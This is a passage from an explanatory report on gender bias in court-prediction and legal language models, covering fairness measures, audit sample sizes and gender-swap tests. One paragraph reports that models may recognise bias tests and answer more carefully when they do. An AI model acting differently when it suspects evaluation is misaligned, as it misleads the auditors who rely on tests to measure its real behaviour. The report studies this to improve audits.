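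Defenders of gender-specific scores can answer that the beer law looked only at age and sex, while a risk score also uses each person's record. Leaving gender out also affects men and women unequally, because the resulting error falls mostly on women. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that American courts treat government decisions based on gender as suspect but sometimes accept them as necessary for a fair result.

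This reply fits decisions about who needs close supervision, where the purpose is to prevent new crimes. It fits decisions about sentence length less well, because a sentence also punishes the past crime, and a man is no more to blame for his crime because men reoffend more often. Skeem and colleagues cite a proposal to reduce sanctions for women in line with their lower risk, provided that men's sanctions stay proportionate to their crimes and records. That would protect men from excessive punishment, but a man would still receive a harsher sanction than a woman with the same record. The government would have to show that this difference is substantially related to its objective, and that a tool with better information could not meet that objective without using gender.

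### What people consider fair

When asked directly, most people seem reluctant to let reoffending models use gender. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, surveyed 234 people in the United States with a bachelor's degree. Only 17.5% thought a reoffending model should use sex, compared with 35.5% for age, 6.0% for race and 91.5% for criminal history.

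In the main experiment, each participant saw 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal records. In each pair, a model had rated one person a low risk and the other a high risk, and the participant said whether the difference was fair. One group saw only the criminal records, while others also saw the defendants' sex, race or age. Participants called the difference fair 54.0% of the time when they saw the records alone and 54.2% of the time when they also saw sex.

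Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a fairness check should consider sex when deciding which defendants are similar, but the experiment gives this little support. It found no sign that showing people a defendant's sex changed their judgements, though it could have missed a difference of about five percentage points. This does not show that people approve of using sex. Of the 21 written explanations that mentioned sex, about two-thirds dismissed it or said it had no influence. The researchers' other argument, that men are more often violent, is about accuracy, not public opinion.

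People who are asked only whether a score should use gender may not know that a score without it can overstate women's risk. Those who reject gender as an input might answer differently after seeing the PCRA figures.

### Whether the argument carries over to court predictions

The case for including gender in reoffending scores depends on the assumption that the outcome label describes the person's own conduct. If women actually reoffend less than men, including gender makes the score more accurate, so officials can treat a low-risk woman as low-risk.

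The argument is weaker when the label is a court's decision, as in one of the two bail models compared in the first section. Suppose that, among defendants with the same charges and record, 10% of women and 15% of men would miss a hearing if released, and that magistrates release 90% of the women and 60% of the men. With gender as an input, a model of missed hearings would predict 10% for women and 15% for men, while a model of the magistrates' decisions would predict 90% and 60%. Both would be calibrated, but the second can't be used to judge whether a 5-point difference in risk justifies a 30-point difference in release. If the court used the second model to decide whom to recommend for release, its recommendations would repeat the magistrates' pattern.

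The same is true of delay. In the previous section's example, the model that used gender exactly matched the true rates because it had learned the court's 10-point penalty against women. A calibration check can't show whether a gap between men and women comes from a penalty or from a difference in their cases.

Gender is justified in a reoffending score because it benefits women, but adding it to a forecast of court decisions does not necessarily benefit them. If a court treats women worse, adding gender makes their forecasts less favourable and can reduce their settlements, as in Elena Marsh's case. An accurate forecast of unequal treatment can still be useful to lawyers and litigants.

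The contrast is less sharp than it appears, because rearrest partly reflects what police do. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias. In their example, police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model trained on arrests can overstate the risk of the group that police arrest more.

The same could happen with gender. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men with a given score commit another crime, but that police arrest 60% of the women who reoffend and 80% of the men who do. Then 30% of the women and 40% of the men with that score will have a new arrest. A score calibrated to arrests would rate the women as lower risk, even though they reoffended at the same rate as the men.

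Police leniency probably does not explain the whole gap in the PCRA study. Researchers generally consider arrests for violent crime a more reliable record of behaviour than arrests for minor offences. If leniency towards women were the main cause, the gap should be smaller for violent crime, but it was larger. This evidence is indirect and does not show how much of the gap in other arrests comes from policing.

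Scores that predict reconviction instead of rearrest would still reflect officials' decisions. In 2023 the federal prison service began work with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction that could replace rearrest in PATTERN. Reconviction excludes arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but it also depends on the decisions of prosecutors and courts, including any difference in how readily they convict women and men.

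## Audits that compare errors between women and men

In a group audit, an auditor runs a model on finished cases and compares its predictions and errors between women and men. The auditor needs to know each person's gender even if the model doesn't use it.

### Choosing the decision and counting the errors

The audit starts from a decision that someone will base on the forecast. If a law firm accepts only claims that a model predicts will win, the harmful mistake is predicting a loss for a good claim, because the plaintiff may never find a lawyer. A plaintiff who pays her own costs and sues whenever the model predicts a win is instead harmed when it predicts a win for a claim that loses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a screening test, where missed cases may matter most, and a decision to detain someone, where a false alarm means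 holding a person who would not have offended.

The auditor next obtains gender labels, takes cases that the model did not see in training and counts four results for each gender. In an invented example with 200 women and 200 men as plaintiffs, the counts are:

| Result in court | Model's prediction | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | Win | 50 | 80 |
| Won | Loss | 30 | 20 |
| Lost | Win | 20 | 30 |
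| Lost | Loss | 100 | 70 |

The common measures all come from these counts:

| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted-win rate (predicted wins among all cases) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| True positive rate (predicted wins among cases won) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| False positive rate (predicted wins among cases lost) | 20 of 120 (16.7%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Precision (cases won among predicted wins) | 50 of 70 (71%) | 80 of 110 (73%) |
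| Accuracy (correct predictions among all cases) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

The model has the same accuracy for women and men and almost the same precision, but it fails on the other three measures. The law firm would turn away 37.5% of the women with winning claims and 20% of the men.

Statistical parity means equal predicted-win rates, equalised odds means equal true and false positive rates, and predictive parity means equal precision. Precision is close to calibration but groups together everyone above the cut-off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that studies validating risk tools mostly report predictive parity, and that equalised odds might have led to a different assessment. Equalised odds could also change the assessment of this model, since precision is one of the measures it passes.

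The model predicts wins for women at 0.64 times the rate for men. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the usual test, the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule was written for employers' selection decisions and fits forecasts poorly. In court, 40% of the women and 50% of the men won, so even a model that predicted every case correctly would have a ratio of 0.80. The 0.64 therefore reflects both the model's errors and the difference in the court's results.

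### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how the base rate ties these measures together. If p is the share of a group that wins, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate.

For the women in the example, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.667 × 0.4 × 0.625, or 16.7%. Suppose a developer adjusts the model until precision is 72% and the true positive rate is 70% for both genders. The false positive rate is then 18% for women and 27% for men. These false positive rates could match only if women and men won equally often or if the model never wrongly predicted a win.

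Chouldechova derived the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the white defendants. (The data error described in the previous section inflated these rates, but the conflict arises whenever rates differ.)

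She also shows how unequal error rates produce unequal outcomes. When one prediction leads to a harsher result than the other, the average gap between groups equals the difference in harshness times the difference in error rates. If an insurer offers $10,000 less to plaintiffs predicted to lose, women who would have won in court receive $1,750 less on average than men who would have won, because the model's true positive rate is 17.5 points lower for women. Among plaintiffs who would have lost, women receive about $1,330 less.

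Statistical parity conflicts with equalised odds for a related reason. If both genders had a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, the model would predict wins for 45% of women and 50% of men, because more men win. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that both conditions can hold with unequal base rates only if the classifier is random. In their invented example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay a mortgage on time. A bank that preselects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group satisfies both conditions, but its selection doesn't help it identify who will repay.

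*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises the wider result that statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration each conflict with the other two when base rates differ. An auditor therefore has to decide which gap matters before seeing the results, and can justify the choice by the harm that gap causes. For the law firm, the gap that matters is the one in true positive rates.

### Splitting by type of case

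The gap in error rates may come from the kinds of case women and men bring. The counts in the example could break down like this:

| | Women's cases (won) | Men's cases (won) | True positive rate, both genders | False positive rate, both genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 150 (50) | 60 (10) | 50% | 10% |
| Other | 50 (30) | 140 (90) | 83% | 50% |

Within each type of case, the model makes errors at the same rate for women and men. It misses half of the winning family claims, and women bring most of those. This still harms women, but the remedy would be better information about family cases, not a correction for gender. In another court, separating the results by case type might instead reveal a gap between women and men that doesn't appear in the overall figures.

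Splitting the cases also leaves fewer in each group to compare. Only ten men in the example won family cases, so the 50% true positive rate for that group is a very rough estimate.

### How many cases an audit needs

The estimates are very uncertain even without the split. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.5-point gap in true positive rates runs from about 4 to 31 points. For precision, the interval runs from 12 points in women's favour to 15 points in men's, so precision could still differ substantially between women and men even though the model passed that test.

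If true positive rates are near 70%, an auditor needs about 1,300 winning cases of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. If 40% of women win, the auditor needs about 3,300 women's cases in total. The rarer the outcome, the more cases the auditor needs. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing medical risk models, the chance of detecting a 5-point gap in error rates was 9% with 500 patients per group and 73% with 8,000. Half of the subgroups in its benchmark had about 300 patients or fewer.

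Gaps are easier to detect when the gap or the group is larger. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a 15-point gap in test data and detected it in about 9% of runs with a subgroup of five people and 95% with 120. It recommends publishing the number of people in each group, the confidence intervals and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. If an audit finds no gap in a small group, the question should count as unresolved.

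*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. In the example, the model predicts a loss in 55% of all cases. If one type of case included only four women, the model would predict a loss for all four 9% of the time by chance alone.

Dividing cases into many small groups can also make a model look less fair than it is. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the differences between groups are too high when some groups are small, because random variation makes the groups look further apart. A figure such as "the largest gap across 30 types of case" needs a correction for this.

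Training adds another source of chance, since the same method can produce different models from different random starting points. El Kacemi and colleagues' bias correction seemed to raise the F1 score by 1.3 points in one training run, but it lowered the score by an average of 1.4 points over five runs.

### Errors in months

An audit of a model that predicts how long a case will take can compare the average signed error, which is the predicted duration minus the actual one, for women and men. Suppose every forecast is wrong by four months. All the women's cases take four months longer than predicted, while half the men's take four months longer and half take four months less. The average signed error is −4 months for women and zero for men. The usual measures of typical error are four months for both groups, so they do not show this difference. These measures include the root mean squared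 error, which Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar reported for Indian courts.

An audit that uses only finished cases leaves out those still open. If the slowest cases are disproportionately women's, the audit will make the forecasts for women look more accurate than they are. One solution is to audit a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether a case will last more than three years, using all cases filed more than three years ago and counting those still open as delayed.

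### Results from the European Court of Human Rights

Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) ran an early gender audit of court predictions as part of *FairLex*, a set of fairness tests for legal language models. They trained a model on 9,000 judgments from 2001 to 2016 to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the state had violated, based on the facts of the case. They then tested it on 1,000 judgments from 2017 to 2019.

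The model's macro-F1, an F1 score that gives rare and common articles equal weight, was 60.6% for female applicants and 54.4% for male applicants. The gap is given as 16.2 points in the text of the paper, but the difference between these scores is 6.2 points. The model predicted women's cases better even though women were the applicants in only 23% of the training cases with a known gender. The region of the state involved doesn't explain the gap, which was 5.5 points in complaints against Central and Eastern European states and 12 points in complaints against other states.

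A gap in F1 is weak evidence of unequal errors because the score depends on the base rate. With a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25% in both groups, a group that wins 40% of its cases has an F1 of 71% and a group that wins 50% has an F1 of 75%. F1 also merges the two kinds of error, so it can't show whether the model predicted success too often or too rarely for women's complaints.

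*FairLex* also includes Chinese criminal cases, where the task was to predict which of six ranges the prison term fell into. The F1 scores were almost equal, at 60.3% for men and 60.1% for women, although 92% of the training cases had male defendants. Chalkidis and colleagues mention an earlier study of Chinese criminal cases that reported severe gender gaps in how consistently models judged them. Similar F1 scores don't contradict that finding, since a model could overestimate men's sentences and underestimate women's and still score the same for both.

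They also tested training methods meant to narrow gaps between groups. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group the model currently predicts worse. V-REx penalises differences between the groups' errors, and IRM is meant to produce one classifier that suits all groups. The table shows results for applicant gender, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Training method | Average macro-F1 | Lower-scoring gender | Higher-scoring gender |
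|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5 | 54.4 | 60.6 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 57.8 | 54.5 | 61.1 |
| Adversarial removal of gender | 54.6 | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Group DRO | 56.3 | 55.0 | 57.6 |
| IRM | 53.8 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| V-REx | 54.6 | 53.2 | 56.0 |

Group DRO reduced the gap from 6.2 points to 2.6, but mostly by lowering the score of the higher-scoring gender. IRM and V-REx narrowed it by lowering both scores. Across all the datasets and attributes, no method reliably reduced disparities. These results would look like improvements if an audit reported only the gap, so audits should also publish each group's score.

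*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) ran eight language models on 1,000 cases from the same collection. It reports a "group disparity", which is the standard deviation of the group scores. With two groups, this is half the gap between their scores, so the table doubles it to show the full gap.

| Model | Average macro-F1 | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 68.4 | 3.0 |
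| GPT-4.1 | 67.3 | 4.8 |
| o4-mini | 63.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 59.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA 8B | 26.0 | 0.4 |
| LLaMA 3B | 15.2 | 2.0 |
| LLaMA 1B | 14.8 | 1.0 |

The published scores don't show which gender each model predicted better. For every model, the gaps between cases against different states were larger than the gaps between genders, reaching up to 21 points.

Mekky and colleagues suggest that greater skill in legal reasoning may make models more sensitive to demographic attributes. A simpler explanation is that when a model is nearly always wrong, its error rates can't differ much between women and men. Their combined fairness score for this court, which covers gender, age and state, is 0.78 for LLaMA 8B and 0.33 for GPT-4.1, so choosing a model by fairness alone would mean choosing one of the least accurate. The accuracy figures may also be inflated, because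 the judgments were public years before these models appeared, and a model trained on them could be recalling results instead of predicting them.

El Kacemi and colleagues report both parity and error-rate gaps for the same court, though they compare texts with and without gendered words rather than women and men. Their results show that the two measures can differ widely. In one training run, the gap in predicted rates for freedom of expression was 3.5 points, while the gap in error rates was 59 points. For the protection of property, the gaps were 32 and 21 points, respectively.

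The error-rate gaps are also very uncertain because the smaller group has only 69 texts. For the right to private and family life, the estimated gap was 10 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 66. Averaged over seven articles and five training runs, the error-rate gap fell from 21.6 to 19.3 points after the bias correction, while the parity gap rose slightly. Both changes were within the variation between runs, but someone who looked at only one measure could have concluded that the correction worked or that it backfired.

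### Missing gender labels

The human rights judgments have no field for the applicant's gender. Chalkidis and colleagues inferred it from pronouns and words such as "Mrs" or "husband", and left it unknown for 3,306 of the 9,000 training cases. In most of those cases, the text probably didn't make clear whom the gendered words described, or there were several applicants. A lack of gendered words can explain only a minority of the unknowns, since El Kacemi and colleagues found at least one in 931 of 1,000 test judgments.

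Leaving out cases where the plaintiff's gender is unknown can change the result. Suppose that, besides the 80 women known to have won in the example, another 40 winning plaintiffs were women whose gender the auditor couldn't identify. Depending on how many of those 40 wins the model predicted, the true positive rate for women could be from 42% to 75%. Auditors can easily publish this range to show whether the missing labels could overturn the finding.

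Mekky and colleagues filled in missing gender labels by asking o4-mini to infer gender from the judgment. This reduced the share of unknown cases from 38.6% to 15.1%, though they also state that 47% of the test cases lacked a label. They checked 50 cases by hand and saw no obvious systematic errors. Even if all 50 were right, the true labelling error rate could be as high as about 6%. They also audited o4-mini as one of their eight models. If it misread the same complicated judgments when assigning gender and when predicting the outcome, its measured gap between women and men could be wrong in a way that the other models' gaps are not.

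Wrong labels can distort an audit, as can wrong guesses from names. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) reports simulations in which a larger sample reduced random error but not the bias from wrong labels. Random error was the bigger problem in most of its scenarios, so an auditor with few cases may reasonably accept imperfect labels. Label errors matter more with millions of cases, as in the Indian data.

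### Past judgments as the correct answer

Every measure in the example except the predicted-win rate is calculated as if the court's decisions were correct. Suppose the court wrongly rejected 20 of the women's claims, so 100 women should have won instead of 80. A model that correctly predicted every recorded decision would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both genders. It would pass any audit of errors even though it reproduced all 20 wrong decisions.

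The predicted-win rates, 40% for women and 50% for men, would show a difference, but the same two rates would appear if 20 fewer women had had good claims. Bargh and colleagues note that many legal and professional frameworks use statistical parity, which compares these rates, because it doesn't require a correct answer for each case. They recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on it. In a court, that check again raises the question of why women win less often.

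Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that the answers in their data are correct only relative to the judges' interpretation of the law. The judges' interpretation is the right standard for a model that forecasts what the court will decide, but not for one that suggests what it should decide.

Evidence that the court treats women and men equally has to come from outside the audit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a hiring study that adjusted its data to give groups equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants, showed a remaining disparity of about 10%. Where such data don't exist or a group is too small, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining the decision procedure, including the features it uses, how the protected attribute could affect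 the outcome, and documented practice.

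## Tests that change only the gender in a case

A swap test runs the same case through a model twice, once with a woman in it and once with a man, and compares the results. Group audits compare women's cases with men's, so a gap may come from other differences between the cases. A swap test keeps the facts the same, so a consistent difference in the results has to come from the model's response to the change in gender.

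### Making the two versions

To test whether a language model's prediction depends on gender, an auditor copies a case file and changes only the claimant's gender. In Elena Marsh's claim for unpaid work, for example, "Elena" becomes "Mark" and "she" becomes "he", but the contract, the dates, the sum and the judge stay the same. The auditor gives the model each version in a separate session, with identical instructions, and records the predicted chance of winning. The same procedure works for predicted sentences and durations. Because one case proves little, the auditor repeats the test with hundreds of cases.

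With a model that uses a table of features, the auditor only has to change one column. In the first section's logistic regression, that moves Marsh's chance from 47.5% to 52.5%. Such a model gives the same answer every time, but a language model often gives different answers to the same text, even when its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) is zero. The auditor therefore needs to run each version several times. Averaging ten runs cuts the random part of the result by about two-thirds.

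Changing a name can change more than gender, because names also suggest age, class and ethnicity. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, describes two extra swaps that help separate these effects. One changes the gender word and the pronouns but keeps the name. The other replaces the name with one of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If replacing "Elena" with "Laura" changes the forecasts as much as replacing it with "Mark", the model is probably reacting to names in general rather than to gender.

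### Steady shifts and random variation

For each case, the auditor subtracts the male version's result from the female version's. The mean of these differences is the average shift. Dividing it by their standard deviation gives a standardised shift:

d_z = mean difference / standard deviation of the differences.

In an invented example, two models each sentence 100 defendants, first as men and then as women:

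| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentence as a woman | 60 cases, by 2 months | 30 cases, by 6 months |
| Shorter sentence as a woman | None | 30 cases, by 6 months |
| Same sentence | 40 cases | 40 cases |
| Average shift | +1.2 months | 0 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.0 to 1.4 | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| d_z | 1.2 | 0 |

Both models change the sentence in 60 cases, but only model A is consistently harsher on women. To find out what caused model B's changes, the auditor runs the male version twice. If about 60 sentences differ between the two runs, random variation explains the result. If only five differ, model B does react to gender, but in opposite directions in different cases, so the effect doesn't show up in the average.

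*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) applied the same statistic to language models that answered surveys as invented people. With 100 respondents, random variation alone produced a d_z of about 0.09, so a value near that is not evidence of an effect. A large d_z can also come from a tiny shift if it is nearly the same in every case. Model A's d_z of 1.2 is very large by the usual standards, but its shift of 1.2 months is only 2% of a five-year sentence. An audit should therefore also report the shift in months.

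### Two earlier tests

Two earlier studies retrained models instead of editing individual cases. In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) trained models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then retrained and retested them on texts in which software had replaced recognised names with labels such as "LOCATION". The best model's F1 score fell from 82.0% to 80.1%, while three others lost less than a point. Chalkidis and colleagues took the larger fall as a sign of bias.

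The test reveals little about gender because the labels hid towns and organisations as well as people, but words such as "she" and "wife" stayed in the text. A fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether the names had made forecasts for women better or worse.

In *Equality before the Law*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) kept the cases the same and varied the model. For each of nine crimes in Chinese court records, they trained one model on women's cases and another on men's, then used both to predict prison terms in the same test cases. Their inconsistency score is the standard deviation of the models' predictions relative to the spread of real sentences. With two models, the standard deviation is half the gap between their predictions. The scores ranged from 0.163 for intentional injury to 0.353 for disrupting public service. When they instead trained one model for each of seven regions,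 the scores ranged from 0.274 to 0.870, and they concluded that gender matters much less than region.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because even if models disagree purely at random, the standard deviation of seven models' predictions is on average about 1.6 times that of two. The regional scores were 1.7 to 2.7 times the gender scores, so much of the difference could come from the number of models.

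Some of the gender scores may also be noise. Wang and colleagues randomly divided one region's fraud cases among seven models, which still scored 0.371. That corresponds to about 0.24 for two models, more than the 0.216 they measured for gender. For traffic offences, the same calculation gives 0.08, below the gender score of 0.251, which suggests a real difference. Both comparisons assume training sets of similar size.

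### Sixteen models as Chinese judges

*LLMs on Trial* tested many more attributes by editing the cases directly. The researchers varied 65 attributes, with 161 possible values in total, in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, which gave 177,100 versions. For each attribute, they left out crimes where it is legally relevant, such as bribery when they varied a defendant's occupation.

They tested 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, most of them small or medium-sized:

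- GLM 4 and GLM 4 Flash
- Qwen2.5 in two sizes
- DeepSeek V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1
- Gemini Flash 1.5 in two sizes
- Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4
- Mistral Nemo and Mistral Small 3
- Nova Lite and Nova Micro
- LFM 7B and LFM 40B

Each model was instructed to act as a judge and return a verdict and a sentence in months, without reasons. The attribute appeared as a separate statement, such as "Defendant is female," which the model was supposed to follow if the rest of the case contradicted it.

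The study's first measure, inconsistency, is the share of cases in which the output changes when the attribute does. Across 15 models at a temperature of zero, it ranged from 7.5% to 58.8%, with a median of 17%. Raising the temperature to 1 increased Phi 4's figure from 17% to 77%. The swaps were the same, so the increase came from randomness. The measure doesn't subtract the changes that would occur if a model received an identical case twice, so it can't show how many changes the attributes caused.

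In this study, bias means a consistent shift in one direction. The researchers compared the logarithm of the sentence between versions of the same case and counted the attributes with a statistically significant effect at the 10% level. About ten of the 96 comparisons per model would be significant by chance. The models had between 12 and 39 such attributes, and 14 of the 15 models had more than chance could easily explain.

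The last measure, unequal inaccuracy, compares the model's errors between versions, using the real sentence as the correct answer. Again, 14 of the 15 models showed more significant differences than chance would produce. But the court gave the real sentence to the original defendant, and nobody knows what it would have given the same person with another gender. The measure also overlaps with bias. The models' predictions were off by 65 months on average, usually because they were too long, and adding months to a prediction that is already too long increases the error. For example, Gemini Flash 1.5 predicted longer sentences for defendants described as women, and its errors for them were 7.4 months larger.

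### Results by role

The table counts the models whose sentences changed significantly when a person was a woman instead of a man. Its percentages are calculated from the published coefficients. The detailed results are incomplete for four models, so the counts are minimums.

| Whose gender changed | Longer sentence with a woman | Shorter sentence with a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | 6 models (by 4 to 11%) | 3 models (by 3 to 4%) |
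| Victim | 2 models (by 1 to 5%) | 1 model (by 1%) |
| Judge | 1 model (by 3%) | 4 models (by 2 to 6%) |
| Prosecutor | None | 3 models (by 3 to 14%) |
| Defence lawyer | None | None |

One or two models in each row could show an effect by chance, so the evidence is weak for victims and much stronger for defendants. Describing the judge as non-binary shortened sentences in seven models, by up to 16%. Describing the defence lawyer as non-binary shortened them in three models and lengthened them slightly in one.

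The researchers write that the models generally treated female defendants more leniently, as earlier research on people had found. But their tables show the opposite for six of the nine models with a significant effect. The test's design may partly explain this result. Most defendants in Chinese criminal cases are men, so "Defendant is female" would contradict other details in a file more often than "Defendant is male" would, and some models may have reacted to the contradiction.

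Adding an irrelevant line to a case could have a larger effect than any gender swap did. LFM 7B's sentence was 40% shorter with a line saying that the judge had no savings than with one saying that the judge had a million yuan.

*LLMs on Trial* also found that more inconsistent models had fewer significant biases, and that raising the temperature reduced the number, from 39 to 12 for Phi 4. Randomness makes a steady shift harder to detect without necessarily making it smaller, so these counts are a poor way to rank models by fairness.

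### Newer models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on invented cases from ten fields, including criminal justice. Their demographic swaps changed names and other signs of identity, often of race, but they did not test gender separately. Each model had to choose between fixed options, and the researchers counted how often a swap changed its choice.

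Swapping demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average. Changing punctuation or replacing a single word with a synonym flipped about 5%, so the demographic swaps had no visible effect beyond the instability that minor edits already cause. Changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8%.

These results are more reassuring than those for the older models, but differences between the tests could explain this. A model that added two months to every woman's sentence would show a large bias in the Chinese test but might never flip a choice between fixed options. The samples were also small. Claude Opus 4.6 changed none of its 100 demographic decisions, but only ten of them concerned criminal justice, so its true flip rate in that area could be as high as about 30%.

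### Checking facts in debt cases

A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on an assistant that checks debt collection files. The assistant uses GPT-4.1 to test each file against seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment, and quotes the passages that support each answer. Court staff make the decision.

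To test the assistant for bias, the researchers ran 155 cases eight times each, replacing the defendant's name throughout the file with one that suggested a woman or a man from one of four racial groups. They then compared the assistant's accuracy across the names, measured against law students' majority answers. The largest average difference was between female and male names, at 0.0076, or about three-quarters of a percentage point.

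They also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen size. For every pair of groups, the data ruled out an average gap of more than two percentage points. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a significant difference.

However, this result measures the assistant's accuracy, not what it recommended. As in the previous section's audit, equal accuracy can hide different errors. Women would fare worse if the assistant's mistakes in their cases were mostly missed defects, which help the company, while its mistakes in men's cases were mostly false alarms. Averaging over seven requirements can also hide a problem with one of them, since a 5-point gap in a single requirement would change the average by only 0.7 points.

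Worledge and colleagues suggest that factual checks, backed by quotations, leave less room for bias than subjective, open-ended questions. They didn't test this by asking the model for an open-ended opinion on the same files, but other studies offer some evidence. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) put 550 sentences into 27 versions that differed only in gender or pronoun. In tests of six model families, judgments of whether the behaviour described was fair varied significantly between versions.

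Basu and Chakraborty came closest to a direct test by having models extract the facts of a case and letting a fixed set of rules make the decision. For all types of swap combined, this reduced the rate of flipped decisions in seven of nine models, including from 5.5% to zero in Kimi-K2.5. But GPT-5.2's rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. Dividing a decision into factual questions therefore helps only if the model answers those questions reliably.

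A model can ignore legally irrelevant facts even when asked an open-ended question. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A legally irrelevant, sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o. The experiment did not vary gender.

### What a swap can miss

Swapping the gender in a case leaves in place the other facts that tend to differ between women's and men's cases. If an auditor changes "mother" to "father" in a Spanish custody appeal, the appeal still contains the request for sole custody, which mostly women make. A model can predict worse outcomes for such requests and still pass the test. In the earlier example of court delays, the model without a gender column would pass every swap test and still underestimate women's risk of delay.

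Some swaps produce an impossible case or a different legal question. If a woman says her employer dismissed her for being pregnant, changing her to a man removes the basis of her claim. *EQUITRIAGE* leaves conditions such as pregnancy and prostate complaints out of its pairs for a similar reason, and Wang and colleagues left out sexual harassment and other gender-sensitive charges. These exclusions make the comparison cleaner, but the results don't cover the cases in which gender may matter most.

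A language model may also recognise a test. A real file is unlikely to state in a separate sentence that the presiding judge is female or has no savings, and a model trained to avoid discrimination might answer more carefully when a case includes such a sentence. *LLMs on Trial* doesn't check for this. Using ordinary names, titles and pronouns makes the test less obvious, but a model could still have learned to handle familiar pairs of names. Basu and Chakraborty found that GPT-5.2 flipped more often on cases built from real COMPAS records than the 11 models together did on invented cases. This is consistent with models recognising invented cases as tests, but GPT-5.2 may also differ from the other models.

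A forecast that changes in a swap test is not always wrong. Ash and colleagues found that female judges in India's criminal courts acquit slightly more often than male judges, so an accurate model of those courts should raise its forecast of acquittal by a little under one percentage point when the judge changes from a man to a woman. A rise of five points would be an error, and so would no change. A model that recommends a verdict, however, should give the same answer whoever the judge is.

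## Predictions about named judges and lawyers

A judge's gender adds almost nothing to a model's forecasts if the model already has her identity and several hundred of her rulings. Developers are more tempted to use gender when a judge is new and has no past rulings. American companies sell forecasts about individual judges, whereas France has made it a crime to analyse judges by name.

### New judges and judges with a record

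Within one judge's cases the gender column never varies, so it can't help a model tell those cases apart. For a judge with only a few rulings, a developer can combine her own record with the average for similar judges:

estimate = (n × her own rate + k × group rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of her past rulings, and k is the number at which her record counts as much as the group average. Suppose that women judges grant 40% of motions to dismiss (requests to end a suit early) and men grant 44%. Suppose also that judges typically differ from their gender's average by 10 percentage points. The usual method divides the variance of a single ruling (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24) by the variance between judges (0.1² = 0.01) and subtracts one, which gives a k of about 23.

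The forecast for a judge with no rulings is then 4 points lower if the judge is a woman. Gender accounts for 2 points of the forecast after 23 rulings and less than 0.4 after 230. It is a weak guide even for new judges, because with these figures a woman picked at random from the bench would still grant more motions than a man picked at random about 39% of the time.

### Thirteen French custody judges

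In *The Judge Variable*, the French legal scholar Guillaume Zambrano tested how much a judge's identity helps predict where children will live after their parents separate. He chose this question because the French Civil Code lists factors that judges may consider but doesn't rank them. His data cover 18,937 appeal rulings, one per child, from 10,306 cases. He trained a separate model for each of the 13 presiding judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on the 11,975 rulings by the other judges.

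The best model for a single judge had an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best general model. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the scores come from different algorithms and test cases. The judge's test set had only 63 rulings, of which the single-judge model predicted 60 correctly. In a second run, with a different balance of training cases, it predicted 57 correctly and its F1 score fell to 86.54%.

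It is fairer to test both models on the same judge's cases. The table does this for the judge with the highest score, to whom Zambrano gave the pseudonym Orillon, using the second run:

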